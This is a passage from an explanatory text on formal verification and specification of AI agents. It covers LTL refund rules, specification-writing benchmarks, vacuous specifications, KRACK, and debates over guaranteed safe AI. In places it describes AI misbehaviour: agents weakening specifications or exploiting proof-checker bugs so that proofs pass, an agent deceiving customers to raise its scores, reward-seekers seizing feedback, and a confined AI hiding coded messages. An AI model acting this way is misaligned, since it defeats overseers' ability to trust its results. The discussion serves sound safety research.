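All the proofs in this section are about a model of the dynamics. The delivery robot's shield has a table that lists the move from cell 2 back to cell 1 as using one unit of battery. Suppose a ramp makes the move use two units. The shield works as designed and lets the robot enter cell 2 with two units, but on the way back the robot stops in cell 1 with an empty battery.

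If no accurate model exists, the agent can learn one, but the learned model may be wrong where data are scarce. Delgrange describes a warehouse robot that trained mostly in the main corridor. Its learned model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe because no forklifts appeared there during training. A verifier that relies on this model would approve the shortcut. Delgrange proposes that the verifier also estimate how reliable the model is in each area and not certify routes with too little data, but presents this as a research agenda rather than a working system.

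Even accurate models have mostly described simple systems. Manganaris and colleagues report that methods that propagate sets of states have succeeded mainly in small simulations of quadrotors, simplified cars and similar systems. Run-time monitoring has worked on more complex real robots, including two-armed ones.

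## Turning intentions into formal specifications

A shield can fail because its table has the wrong values for battery use. A specification can also fail because it doesn't express what people want. No proof can detect this mismatch, because a proof checker can't compare a formula with an intention that exists only in people's heads or in an English policy document.

### One sentence, two formulas

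Suppose the shop's policy says, "Get the customer's confirmation before issuing a refund." Here are two translations into LTL:

$$
\begin{aligned}
A &= \neg\text{refund}\; W\; \text{confirmed}\\
B &= A \wedge \Box(\text{refund} \rightarrow \bigcirc A)
\end{aligned}
$$

Formula A, the confirmation rule from the monitoring example, forbids refunds until the customer has confirmed. Formula B adds that after every refund, the customer must confirm again before the next one. Both look right, but they disagree about the following conversation, which starts with 60 of Ana's 100 dollars already refunded:

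| Step | Event | Formula A | Formula B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana confirms a refund of 25 dollars | satisfied from now on | no violation |
| 2 | `refund(A1, 25)` | allowed | allowed |
| 3 | `refund(A1, 15)` | allowed | violated |

The refund limit doesn't block the extra 15 dollars, because the total only reaches 100. A monitor that enforces A allows the extra payment, while one that enforces B blocks it. Ana may have wanted that money as store credit, or she may be glad to have it. The English sentence doesn't show which formula the shop meant, so the translator has to ask or guess.

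Formula B is also false for a conversation that ends with a properly confirmed refund, because ○A is always false at the last step of a finite trace. The shop can fix this by replacing ○A with ¬○¬A, which is true at the last step. Neither formula compares amounts, so the agent could still pay 40 dollars after Ana had confirmed 25.

### Translating planning problems

Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck of the whole field. Their main evidence is a benchmark from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language kept the original meaning. Those figures are for two models that are now old.

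A problem file in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) lists some objects, the facts that hold at the start, and the goal. A conventional planner then searches for a plan. Planetarium pairs 145,918 English descriptions with correct problem files for three kinds of puzzle, including stacking blocks. To grade a model's file, Zuo and colleagues turn it and the correct file into graphs of objects and facts, add every fact that the goal implies, and check whether the objects can be matched so that the graphs are identical.

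GPT-4o wrote files with valid syntax 96.1% of the time and solvable files 94.4% of the time, but only 24.8% described the right problem. In about 70% of cases, a planner would have found a plan for a different problem from the one described. The 34.2% figure is for Gemma 2 27B, an open model, after further training for the task. A large share of the errors came from models declaring types of objects that the puzzle didn't have, so not every failure was a misunderstanding of the English.

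Newer models do far better. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested models on about 60 Planetarium problems. On the first attempt, without worked examples, GPT-5.5 got 93.2% right and Claude Opus 4.7 96.7%. The small model GPT-4.1-mini got only 18.3%, so the higher scores are not simply the result of an easier sample than the original test.

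The same models did worse on problems with durations and quantities, which resemble a refund policy more closely than block-stacking problems do. After up to two rounds of repair, 98.3% of GPT-5.5's files passed every automatic check, but only 6.7% matched the reference file. For Opus 4.7, the figures were 93.3% and 25.0%. The match rates understate the models' accuracy, because a file can differ from the reference and still mean the same thing. On the Planetarium problems, all of Opus 4.7's repaired files had the right meaning, but only 76.7% matched. The models' accuracy on the harder problems is therefore unknown.

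One of the automatic checks used a language model to compare each file with the English description. Rosa and colleagues inspected 24 of the model's verdicts by hand and agreed with 13. In the other 11, the model had accepted 3 unfaithful files and rejected 8 faithful ones.

### Writing preconditions and postconditions

Unlike a planning problem, which describes one situation, a program specification has to cover every input. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, May 2026) tested AI agents on writing such specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. For each problem, the agent had to write a precondition that accepts exactly the valid inputs and a postcondition that accepts exactly the correct outputs. It wrote them for Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, and did not have to write the program itself.

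Verus specifications are logical formulas that normally can't run, so the team extended Verus to turn them into executable checks. Each specification then had to give the right verdict on every test case, with an average of about 230 cases per problem. Many cases came from "hacks", inputs that contestants designed to break one another's programs. Hacks supply realistic wrong answers, which ordinary test suites mostly lack.

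The agents could run Verus and try three sample cases, with a budget of $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem. The table gives the percentage of problems whose specification passed. The last column counts only the cases that a specification should accept.

| Model | All cases | Only valid inputs and correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8 | 82.4 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8 | 76.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1 | 58.7 |
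| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3 | 31.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5 | 24.8 |

Nearly a fifth of GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications accepted every valid case but also at least one invalid one. This kind of error goes unnoticed until someone tests an invalid case. The three lowest-scoring models, all open, often failed because their specifications didn't compile, which is much less dangerous because nobody could mistake them for working specifications.

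In one problem, the program must split all the whole numbers from *l* to *r* into pairs whose greatest common divisor (gcd) is 1. GPT-5.3-Codex's postcondition required that the two numbers in a pair not both be even. Every pair with gcd 1 meets this condition, but so does the pair (3, 6), whose gcd is 3. For the numbers 3 to 6, the specification accepted the wrong answer (4, 5), (3, 6), so a verifier could certify a program that gives it.

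Agarwal and colleagues found three recurring kinds of error. The last column of the table shows what each would look like in a specification of `refund`.

| Error | Case from the benchmark | Refund version |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition too weak | The problem promises that all but one of the rectangles share a point, and the specification omits this | *x* ≤ paid, which ignores earlier refunds |
| Postcondition too weak | Accepts the pair (3, 6) | The total rises by at most *x*, so the tool may pay nothing |
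| Postcondition too strict | Rejects 13, the correct number of whole-number points in a circle of radius 2 | The total must end below the payment, so Ana can't get her last 40 dollars |

The harm a weak precondition does depends on how it is used. In a proof about the code of `refund`, the precondition is an assumption. If it is too weak, the proof has to cover more inputs, and correct code may fail to verify, which wastes time but doesn't let incorrect code pass. But if the harness uses the precondition *x* ≤ paid to decide which calls to allow, it lets overpayments through.

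Most of the failures did not come from misunderstanding the problem. Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex to write ordinary Python programs for 187 problems it had specified incorrectly, and it solved 153. Its specifications were also inconsistent. In three attempts at the whole benchmark, it specified 75.6% of problems correctly at least once but only 34.8% correctly every time.

### Translating an agent's policy

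Kamath and colleagues report a more encouraging result, that frontier models can translate written policies into Agent-C's rule language. This differs from Planetarium's result partly because the models are newer. The task is also narrower than the one in Verus-SpecGym, since each rule forbids one kind of mistake, whereas a full postcondition must exclude every wrong answer. A rule such as "identify the customer before opening an order" has a standard form, and the translator mostly has to fill in the names of known tools.

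The grading relied on inputs that contestants had found over years of trying to break Codeforces solutions, and a company policy doesn't come with such a collection. The gift-card formula that Kamath and colleagues used accepts a stranger's card, and a test can reveal this only if it includes such a card. So it is reasonable to expect current models to write a good first draft of an agent's policy, but much less reasonable to enforce that draft without testing it.

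### Specifications that rule nothing out

A *vacuous specification* holds whatever the system does. Suppose the shop writes □(refund_issued → approved), but its labeller uses the name `refund` and never sets `refund_issued`. An implication with a false left side is true, so the formula holds in every trace, including one in which the agent refunds every customer without approval. A Hoare triple is also vacuous if no state satisfies its precondition, such as one that requires both refunded = 0 and refunded = 60. The triple is then true for every command and postcondition.

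A *tautological* specification only repeats what the code does. Suppose the harness mistakenly checks *x* ≤ paid. A model that reads this code may write the specification "the harness pays *x* only if *x* ≤ paid". The proof will succeed because the specification contains the same mistake as the code.

Comparing formulas with one another doesn't remove these problems. *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (Li, Tian and Zhong, 2025) presents AutoSafeLTL, a system that checks each generated formula against a list of given safety rules. It turns both into automata and tests whether every trace the formula allows obeys the rules. If one doesn't, a language model uses that counterexample to revise the formula. The final formulas never violated the rules, but a formula that allows no traces would also pass this test.

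Li and colleagues assume that the safety rules are right, and their own example shows why this is a large assumption. In it, a car drives straight, turns right, drives on and turns left. Read literally, the safety rule says that the car must either at some moment both turn right and drive straight for 500 metres, without also turning left, or be arriving at its destination at every moment of the trip. An ordinary trip, in which the car turns and drives straight at different times, breaks this rule.

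### Withholding the code

Several defences against bad specifications don't require anyone to know the right formula in advance. Moon and Varshney used one against tautologies in the pipeline that wrote their proofs about PocketFlow. The model that derived the safety property received a description of the interface and a template for properties, but not the code, so it couldn't copy the code's behaviour. A later step had access to the code but could not change the property.

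They then put each specification through three automatic tests:

1. The specification must parse and pass Dafny's type checks within 30 seconds.
2. The pipeline strips the invariant down to almost nothing and deletes the supporting proofs. Verification must now fail. If it still succeeds, the theorem demanded too little.
3. A language model inserts a plausible mistake into the proof file. Verification must fail again, or the specification can't distinguish a faithful description of the system from a faulty one.

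All of Moon and Varshney's specifications passed, including a partly empty one written when the model had the code for comparison. It was for an agent that searched documents before answering questions, and the template had no suitable field for this agent's sensitive actions. The model identified the mismatch and left the corresponding field empty. The safety condition applied to every entry in that field, so with no entries it was always true. Dafny accepted the proof, although nothing was monitoring the agent's sensitive actions.

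The same thing would happen if the shop reused a template for file-reading agents. "Every file the agent has read is in the workspace" is true of a refund agent that reads no files, and it places no limit on refunds. The three tests missed the problem because they examined a different part of the proof. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each safety condition applies to something in at least one reachable state. For the shop, this means finding a run in which `refund` becomes true.

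When the model couldn't see the code, it substituted one of the template's fields for the missing one, and the condition was not vacuous. But the comparison covered only four runs on two agents. On the agent that fitted the template, the specifications were nearly the same whether or not the model saw the code, and neither was tautological. The results show that a vacuous condition can survive strict checks, but they are weak evidence about how much withholding the code helps in general.

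### Testing a specification

*Mutation* introduces a deliberate error to check whether the proof or the tests detect it. The shop can delete the check refunded + *x* ≤ paid from its harness and run the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification doesn't forbid overpayment. The shop can also mutate the formula, for example by replacing formula B with formula A, and run both on its test traces. If every trace gets the same verdict under both formulas, the tests can't show whether the shop has the rule it wanted.

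The tests therefore need both good and bad traces. For the confirmation rule, a useful set would include one confirmed refund, a refund without confirmation, two refunds after one confirmation, and a conversation that ends immediately after a refund. The last two reveal the trap in formula B and the difference between the formulas. The shop's past complaints and frauds could serve the same purpose as the hacks on Codeforces.

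A modest number of varied test cases can expose most faulty specifications. In Verus-SpecGym, the first 25 to 50 cases of each kind did so, and further cases mainly revealed the same faults. But people who overlook a situation when writing a specification may overlook it again when writing the test cases.

Having a language model judge specifications is less reliable than running such tests. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications from the same benchmark, it approved 49 of the 191 that compiled but failed the test cases, and rejected 26 of 336 that had passed.

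Human review helps. In the robot tests by Yang and colleagues, an expert's corrections removed the last violations. But formulas are easy to misread. In one Verus-SpecGym problem, the program must choose the best of several rectangles. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a formula for comparing two rectangles and gave it a sensible name, but never used it. The specification therefore accepts any rectangle that the input allows, though someone skimming the file would probably conclude that it requires the best one. Reviewers are more likely to notice such a gap if they are also shown a concrete trace that the specification accepts and asked whether it should.

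### Weakening a specification until the proof succeeds

A correct specification can become wrong if an AI agent edits it to make a proof succeed. Suppose an agent has to make Dafny accept the shop's harness, which checks *x* ≤ paid, against the postcondition refunded ≤ paid. The proof fails, as it should. The agent can correct the harness, weaken the postcondition to "each refund is at most the payment", or add the precondition refunded = 0. All three changes make the proof succeed, but only correcting the harness keeps the shop from refunding more than was paid.

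Rosa and colleagues saw a related effect in a setting that involved no proofs. When GPT-4.1-mini revised its files for three kinds of planning problem in response to automatic feedback, the share that passed all the checks rose from 40.0% to 41.7%, but the share that matched the reference fell from 66.7% to 56.7%. Some of the files that stopped matching may still have had the right meaning.

The obvious defence is to freeze the specification before anyone writes the code or the proof. Moon and Varshney let their repair step edit only the proof file, and they describe another system, ATLAS, which freezes its contracts before it writes the implementation. If a frozen specification turns out to be wrong, a person should have to approve any change to it, since an agent could make its proof easier to complete by weakening the specification.

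### Sloppy proofs

AI-written code can be sloppy even when it is formal. A proof checker will reject an invalid proof, but a careless definition can make a theorem trivial. If the real program is too complicated, a model may also rewrite it in a simpler form and prove the simpler program correct. For the shop, the simpler program might leave out partial refunds, which are where the overpayment happens.

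A model with a strong incentive to produce an accepted proof may also exploit the proof software. The prover ACL2 lets users load their own code under a "trust tag", and this code can make ACL2 accept 1 + 1 = 3. The public issue tracker for Agda, another proof language, lists dozens of bugs, most now fixed, that let users prove false statements. Lean lets users define new notation and run code while it processes a file, so a theorem may not mean what it appears to mean.

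Verification still greatly reduces what people have to check. A proof may run to thousands of lines, but people don't need to read them if a trustworthy checker has accepted it. They do need to read the theorem and the definitions it uses, and they can write these themselves so that an AI cannot manipulate them. A separate checker can then confirm that the proof establishes exactly that theorem and uses only permitted axioms. Lean now has such a tool, Comparator, for proofs from untrusted authors.

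This reply is convincing when the theorem is much shorter than the program. The shop's refund limit fits on one line, and a manager could learn to read it in an afternoon. The reply is less convincing when the theorem has to describe a compiler, a computer chip or customer behaviour, because the description may be as long as the program and just as hard to review.

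## Why verified components can still produce bad outcomes

People can read a specification, agree with every line of it and still get a result they don't want. Suppose Ana's order A1 was an electric heater, and the agent works under four rules: the refund limit, the identification rule, the confirmation rule and the payment rule. Here is a conversation that obeys all of them:

| Step | Event |
|---|---|
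| 1 | Ana writes that the heater has scorched her carpet and asks for the rest of her money back |
| 2 | `find_user` returns user 7, and `get_order(A1)` shows that user 7 owns the order |
| 3 | The agent accepts the return, asks Ana to confirm a refund of 40 dollars, and adds that the heater is safe on its low setting |
| 4 | Ana confirms the 40 dollars |
| 5 | `refund(A1, 40)` brings the total to 100 dollars |

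A monitor has nothing to block here, but the heater isn't safe on any setting. Because the agent told nobody about the fault, Ana keeps using the heater and the shop keeps selling the same model.

Let *T* be the set of runs the agent can produce, where a run includes everything that happens in the world as a result. Let *S* be the runs that satisfy the specification, and *G* the runs whose outcome the shop and its customers would accept. A proof establishes that *T* ⊆ *S*, if its assumptions hold. The shop wants *T* ⊆ *G*, which would follow if *S* ⊆ *G*. The proof provides no evidence that *S* ⊆ *G*, and the heater conversation is a counterexample because it is in *S* but not in *G*.

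The shop can add a rule that the agent must pass safety complaints to a human, which removes this run from *S*. But *G* has no formal definition, so the shop can't use a proof checker to determine when it has added enough rules. Rules about traces also can't distinguish between two runs with the same trace, even if only one ends in harm. If the heater had not been faulty and a cigarette had scorched the carpet, the trace could have been the same and the outcome harmless.

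Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether they built a system correctly, from validation, which checks whether it was the right system to build. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply lessons from industrial disasters to AI. They argue that engineers usually verify and validate components, and that neither check generally shows how a complex system made of those components will behave in real use.

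### A property nobody wrote down

The heater conversation went wrong because no rule mentioned dangerous products. Similar gaps occur in software that experts have specified carefully. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that run across several computers and have machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs through code review and testing.

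Some of the problems were in the specifications. The lecture notes in MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems* give the example of "at-most-once" execution. When a computer gets no reply to a request, it usually sends the request again. At-most-once execution means the receiver acts on only one of the copies. If the specification doesn't require this, a server that acts on both copies still satisfies it.

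Suppose Ana has agreed to a refund of 20 dollars, and the network loses the payment service's reply. The harness's networking code sends the request again, and the service pays another 20 dollars. The total is now 60 + 20 + 20 = 100 dollars, which is still within the limit. The trace records only one confirmed refund, although the shop has paid two.

More recent cases follow the same pattern. The compression library that AI agents proved correct in 2026 crashed while reading archive headers, which no theorem covered. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* concerns programs based on Raft, a method for keeping data consistent across several computers. Raft's formal specification covers only the core of the protocol, and programmers have to turn it into working code themselves. Antithesis sells testing software, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but it also credits the formal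 specification with preventing far more bugs than remain.

### A stand-in for the goal

Many rules refer to something easy to record instead of the thing that matters. Kroll and colleagues describe a model that American healthcare providers used to choose patients for extra care. It was supposed to find the sickest patients, but it measured illness by the cost of past care. Black patients spend far less on healthcare than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers missed this even though they had worried about bias.

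Nobody had formally verified that model, but proving that it predicted costs accurately would not have corrected the fault, which was using costs at all. The refund agent's rules also rely on proxies. They use a successful search as a proxy for a customer's identity, so an agent could satisfy an authentication rule with an invented John Doe.

A more capable agent makes this problem worse, even if nobody changes the rules. Suppose the shop trains its agent to increase the share of complaints that customers mark as resolved, and a monitor enforces the four rules throughout. Most ways of increasing the share involve helping people, but the agent could also falsely tell customers that their complaint will expire unless they mark it as resolved, which no rule forbids.

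Suppose that one in 10,000 of the strategies available to the agent is permitted and bad for customers but scores higher than honest help. Training that tries ten strategies at random has a 0.1% chance of finding one, while training that tries 100,000 is almost certain to find one and will keep it because it scores best. The monitor doesn't prevent this because it removes only the strategies outside *S*. A capable model needs far fewer attempts because it can infer from the rules what they permit.

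In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) list the gap between what developers specify and what they intend among the main reasons to worry about advanced AI. They add that a correct goal is not enough, because a system rewarded through human feedback might get the highest reward by taking control of the feedback mechanism.

Not every rule weakens in this way. The refund limit applies directly to money, which is what the shop wants to protect, so the harness proof is equally useful however capable the agent is. The rules most at risk are those that use a recorded event, such as a ticked box, to represent a fact about a person.

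### An assumption about the surroundings that fails

Some of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found crashed servers, others returned wrong results to users, and others invalidated the guarantees that the proofs were supposed to provide. The researchers trace the bugs to violated assumptions that the verified parts relied on. A verified program still has to send its messages through an unverified operating system, and the code that connects the two has to match how that system behaves.

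The Hoare triple {*P*} *c* {*Q*} remains true, but *P* is false when *c* runs. Suppose the shop's payment provider updates its software to treat amounts as cents instead of dollars. The agent calls `refund(A1, 40)`, the harness records a total of 100, and Ana receives 40 cents. Rerunning the proof would not reveal the problem, because the harness has not changed.

The study is better evidence about where to test than about whether proofs are worthwhile. The bugs arose where verified code interacted with things the proof didn't cover, so MIT's notes recommend testing specifications and fuzzing these interfaces. For the shop, that would mean sending the payment service duplicate requests and odd amounts, interrupting its connections, and comparing the bank statement with the harness's records.

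An assumption can also fail when someone moves a component to a new setting. Kroll and colleagues give the example of the 737 MAX-8. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem was safe because it had worked well in a military tanker, the KC-46. The MAX-8 version differed in important ways that nobody explained to the pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed. Evidence about how a component behaves in one aircraft depends on that aircraft, just as a proof depends on its assumptions.

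### Correct parts that interact badly

Wi-Fi is a clear example of how two sound proofs can fail to make one secure system. Under the WPA2 standard, a device joining a network exchanges four messages with the access point, in what is called the 4-way handshake. They already share a secret, such as one based on the Wi-Fi password. Each contributes a fresh random number, and they combine these numbers with the secret to make a session key.

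As Vanhoef (2017), in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, recounts, researchers had proved that the session key stays secret. They had also proved that the protocol which encrypts data with this key is secure. For over a decade, nobody found an attack except guessing the password. Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens then broke the handshake as follows:

1. The access point sends message 3. The device installs the session key, sets its packet counter to the starting value and replies with message 4.
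2. The attacker blocks message 4. The device, which considers the handshake finished, starts sending encrypted data.
3. The access point has received no reply, so it sends message 3 again.
4. The device installs the same key a second time and resets its packet counter.
5. The next packets use the same key and the same counter values as the earlier ones. The cipher therefore produces the same stream of bits to hide them.

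This causes the same leak as using a one-time pad twice. An attacker who knows or can guess one of the two messages can read the other.

The theorem about the handshake remains true because the attacker never learns the key. The theorem about encryption also remains true because it assumes that no counter value is used twice with the same key. But Hoare's sequence rule can't join the two proofs, because the handshake's postcondition doesn't imply the precondition for encryption. The postcondition is that only the two devices know the key, and the precondition also requires every counter value used with that key to be new.

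A later formal analysis, *Countering the Kracks Caused by Cracking the Counters*, models the handshake and the encryption together and lets the attacker exploit repeated counter values. The model reproduces the attack when there are no countermeasures, but with suitable ones the session key is provably secret and the handshake authenticates both sides. Formal methods could therefore handle the attack once both parts were in one model.

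The shop could run into a similar problem with two agents. Suppose one agent refunds money to cards, another issues store credit, and each has a verified harness that keeps its own total at or below the price of the order. Both proofs are correct. Ana can still receive 100 dollars on her card and 100 dollars in credit, because

$$\text{refunds} \le 100 \;\wedge\; \text{credit} \le 100$$

does not imply refunds + credit ≤ 100. Proving the two agents correct again, more carefully, would not help. The shop needs a rule about the sum, and one place through which both kinds of payment must pass.

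Kroll and colleagues call safety an *emergent* property, meaning that it is simpler to describe for the whole system than for its components. They argue that much AI safety work concentrates on components, such as improving a model's benchmark scores or adding a filter. They propose mostly organisational remedies, such as giving senior staff responsibility for safety and rewarding people who raise awkward objections. A proof can't supply these, but they might well catch problems that a proof misses.

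### The case for guaranteed safe AI

One response to the gap between *S* and *G* is to write specifications about outcomes in the world instead of tool calls. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a family of methods for this, which they call *guaranteed safe AI*. It has three components:

- A **world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A **safety specification** is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
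- A **verifier** produces a proof or another checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

The delivery robot's shield is a small example with all three parts. The world model is the table of moves and battery levels, the specification is that the battery must never be empty away from the charger, and the verifier is the backward calculation. Dalrymple and colleagues want the same three parts for systems that could cause catastrophes. They require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Ideally, society would decide collectively how much risk the specification allows.

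Dalrymple and colleagues argue mainly that testing can't justify enough confidence that an AI system is safe. Testers spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a trigger for bad behaviour that is cryptographically hard to find. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

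The comparison with bridge engineering shows that good models make engineering much safer, which is weaker than the conclusion it is meant to support. Bridge engineers combine their models with generous safety margins, inspections and experience of past collapses, and they don't prove that a bridge will stand. Nobody knows how to build an equally good model of what a capable AI might do.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, turned the proposal into a programme. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes a plan to build a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system act only within verified limits. The programme was meant to refute the claims that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that verified systems could not compete economically, and that nobody would use them. It aimed for a working demonstration in an area such as balancing an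 electricity grid.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds have made the most detailed objections to Guaranteed Safe AI. Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, quotes and answers them in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

Dickson argues that any proof will be about a simplified and uncertain representation of the world. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that its software would not fail because of certain internal bugs, but had proved nothing about the landing itself or the effects of a transistor failure. Dickson adds that a useful model would need detailed data about the starting conditions, and that this data is often impossible to collect.

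Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that developers who have proved an AI safe according to a world model must still convince everyone else that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time listing specific threats and asking why each would or wouldn't cause harm.

Ammann accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but replies that the model only has to be a *sound overapproximation* rather than exact, meaning that it allows everything that can really happen. If every future the model allows is safe, then the real one is too. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be sound. Such a model also needs only limits on the starting conditions instead of exact measurements.

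The delivery robot's shield failed because its table listed a move as using one unit of battery when a ramp made it use two. If the table instead listed every move as using one or two units, the shield would have to plan for two. To get home safely, the robot would then need two units in cell 1 and four in cell 2. It leaves the charger with four, so it could visit cell 1 but could never arrive in cell 2 with enough. The new guarantee would hold despite the ramp, but the robot would serve one cell instead of two. In a more complicated world, the same caution could leave a robot with no permitted moves.

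Ammann and the critics disagree most sharply about biology. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had proposed DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. Hatfield-Dodds objects that this requires roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann replies that showing a virus can't infect people doesn't require simulating a whole human body. It would be enough to check that no pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells lets the virus in. This test would also block some useful gene therapies, so Ammann suggests allowing a sequence if an antibody against it is available.

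The reply makes the problem smaller partly by changing the specification. A virus that destroys wheat would pass because it can't enter human cells, and a sequence that codes for a poison could pass too. Each would need its own rule, which someone would have to think of first. Ammann concedes that even the narrower check is beyond current capabilities.

Another defence is to monitor the system in use and switch to a simpler backup controller if observations stop matching the model. A guarantee that depends on a model is worth having, but so is monitoring, because the model may be wrong. A reader who commented on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* thought monitoring an excellent idea but said it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee, which goes too far when the guarantee depends on a model. For monitoring to help, though, it has to detect the problem before the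 harm occurs, and the backup has to work in conditions that the model failed to predict.

Dickson also thinks advocates are promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe answers that the specification may include probabilities of harmful outcomes. Dalrymple and colleagues allow several kinds of guarantee, from a proof that covers all inputs to an estimate that becomes reliable only with unlimited computing time. Such an estimate is much weaker than the word "guaranteed" suggests, because in finite time it may miss a way the system could fail.

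### Problems that involve people

The objection about the social world is stronger than the one about physics. Ammann intends guaranteed safe AI for systems that may be too dangerous to interact with directly, partly because they could exploit human psychology. Another reader asked how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, meaning a range of predictions that is certain to include what actually happens. Such a range can be narrow enough to be useful for a battery ("one or two units"), but for a person who has just read a persuasive message, it may have to include almost every possible reaction.

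Ammann largely concedes this point. The post says the approach suits areas with a solid scientific basis, such as electricity grids and supply chains. It is less suited to problems that depend on individual people's choices, and Ammann doesn't consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. By this standard, a proof could cover the refund agent's payments but not its advice about the heater. Ruling out that advice would require a model of heaters and of what Ana does after reading a message.

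Ammann proposes keeping a dangerous AI away from people and letting it return only solutions that a verifier can check. The AI might still hide something in a correct solution, such as a coded message to another system. To limit this, the verifier could also require a proof that no other solution is correct. The AI can then only give that solution or decline, so it can communicate at most one bit. This works for calculating how much money the shop still owes Ana, but not for writing her a reply, because many different replies would be acceptable.

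Dantas and colleagues found a similar trade-off in current systems for language-model agents. No system they reviewed is sound, complete and scalable while also reliably connecting its formulas to their real meaning and keeping the agent useful.

### ARIA's change of direction

ARIA has since narrowed its £59 million programme, which is due to end in late 2027. It stopped looking for a team to develop specialised AI for the project and moved the £18 million for that work to its software tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models had improved so quickly that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway.

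The agency also cancelled a second round of funding for applications in the physical world. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the original plan relied on the hypothesis that developers might not make dangerous AI openly available, and events have since proved it false. Existing projects could finish. Ammann took over from Dalrymple, who became an adviser. New applications focus on cybersecurity, and one candidate is a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. Funding for cybersecurity work is available on a rolling basis, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*.

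In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann gives another reason for the change. ARIA had hoped governments would agree to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers, but such an agreement now looks less likely to come in time, so the programme aims to make society more resilient to attacks. As AI takes over finding proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, and ARIA is funding tools that help people examine these.

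The new direction fits the critics' view of where proofs work best. Software is already a formal object, so it can be modelled exactly, unlike a city. In an earlier American programme, HACMS, verified software withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including on a helicopter. But ARIA said it changed direction because of the speed of AI progress, and did not report that modelling the physical world had failed. It cancelled the larger tests, so the dispute remains mostly unresolved.

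### The argument from Kolmogorov complexity

Some researchers have tried to show that verification can never be complete. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, uses *Kolmogorov complexity*, a measure of how much information a string of symbols contains. The Kolmogorov complexity *K*(*x*) of a string *x* is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop can print them. A million random digits almost certainly have high complexity because the program has to contain nearly all of them.

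Hasan encodes an AI system's input, its output and the policy as one string *x*, and writes *P*(*x*) for "the output obeys the policy". The theorem is that for any sound proof system, and any sufficiently large *n*, there is no *x* for which the system can prove

$$P(x) \wedge K(x) > n$$

The argument adapts one that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974:

1. Suppose the system could prove such statements for arbitrarily large *n*.
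2. A program could then go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that proves such a statement for a given *n*, and print its *x*.
3. This program consists of a fixed part plus the number *n*. Writing *n* takes only about log₂ *n* bits, which is 20 bits for a million.
4. So *x* has a program much shorter than *n*, if *n* is large. But the system is sound, so *K*(*x*) really is greater than *n*, which is a contradiction.

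Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity, but this doesn't follow. The theorem rules out proving both *P*(*x*) and that *x* is complex, because the complexity of *x* can't be proved. Nothing in the theorem prevents the verifier from proving *P*(*x*) alone.

The refund limit is a counterexample. Suppose a request for 40 dollars comes with a message of a million random characters. The harness checks that 60 + 40 ≤ 100, which is equally easy whatever the message contains. It can certify every compliant request this way, however complex. It can't prove that a request is complex, but the shop doesn't need that proof.

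Hasan recommends that every output carry its own proof of compliance. This is a reasonable design, and Koomullil's certificates are an example. But if one fixed checker could accept a valid proof for every compliant output, a fixed verifier could certify all of them after all.

### What no rulebook can do

Verification has a limit when the policy covers everything a program might ever do. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI and decides which may run. The gatekeeper must base every decision on evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

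Suppose the refund agent submits a script that searches for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and refunds every customer in full if it finds one. The script is safe if and only if no such number exists. Goldbach's conjecture says that none does, but nobody has proved or refuted it. More generally, a script can run any computation and do something forbidden if the computation ends. A method that could prove that every safe script is safe could therefore prove that every computation that never ends doesn't end, which Turing's result on the halting problem rules out.

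Pérez-Acle's results differ between kinds of rule:

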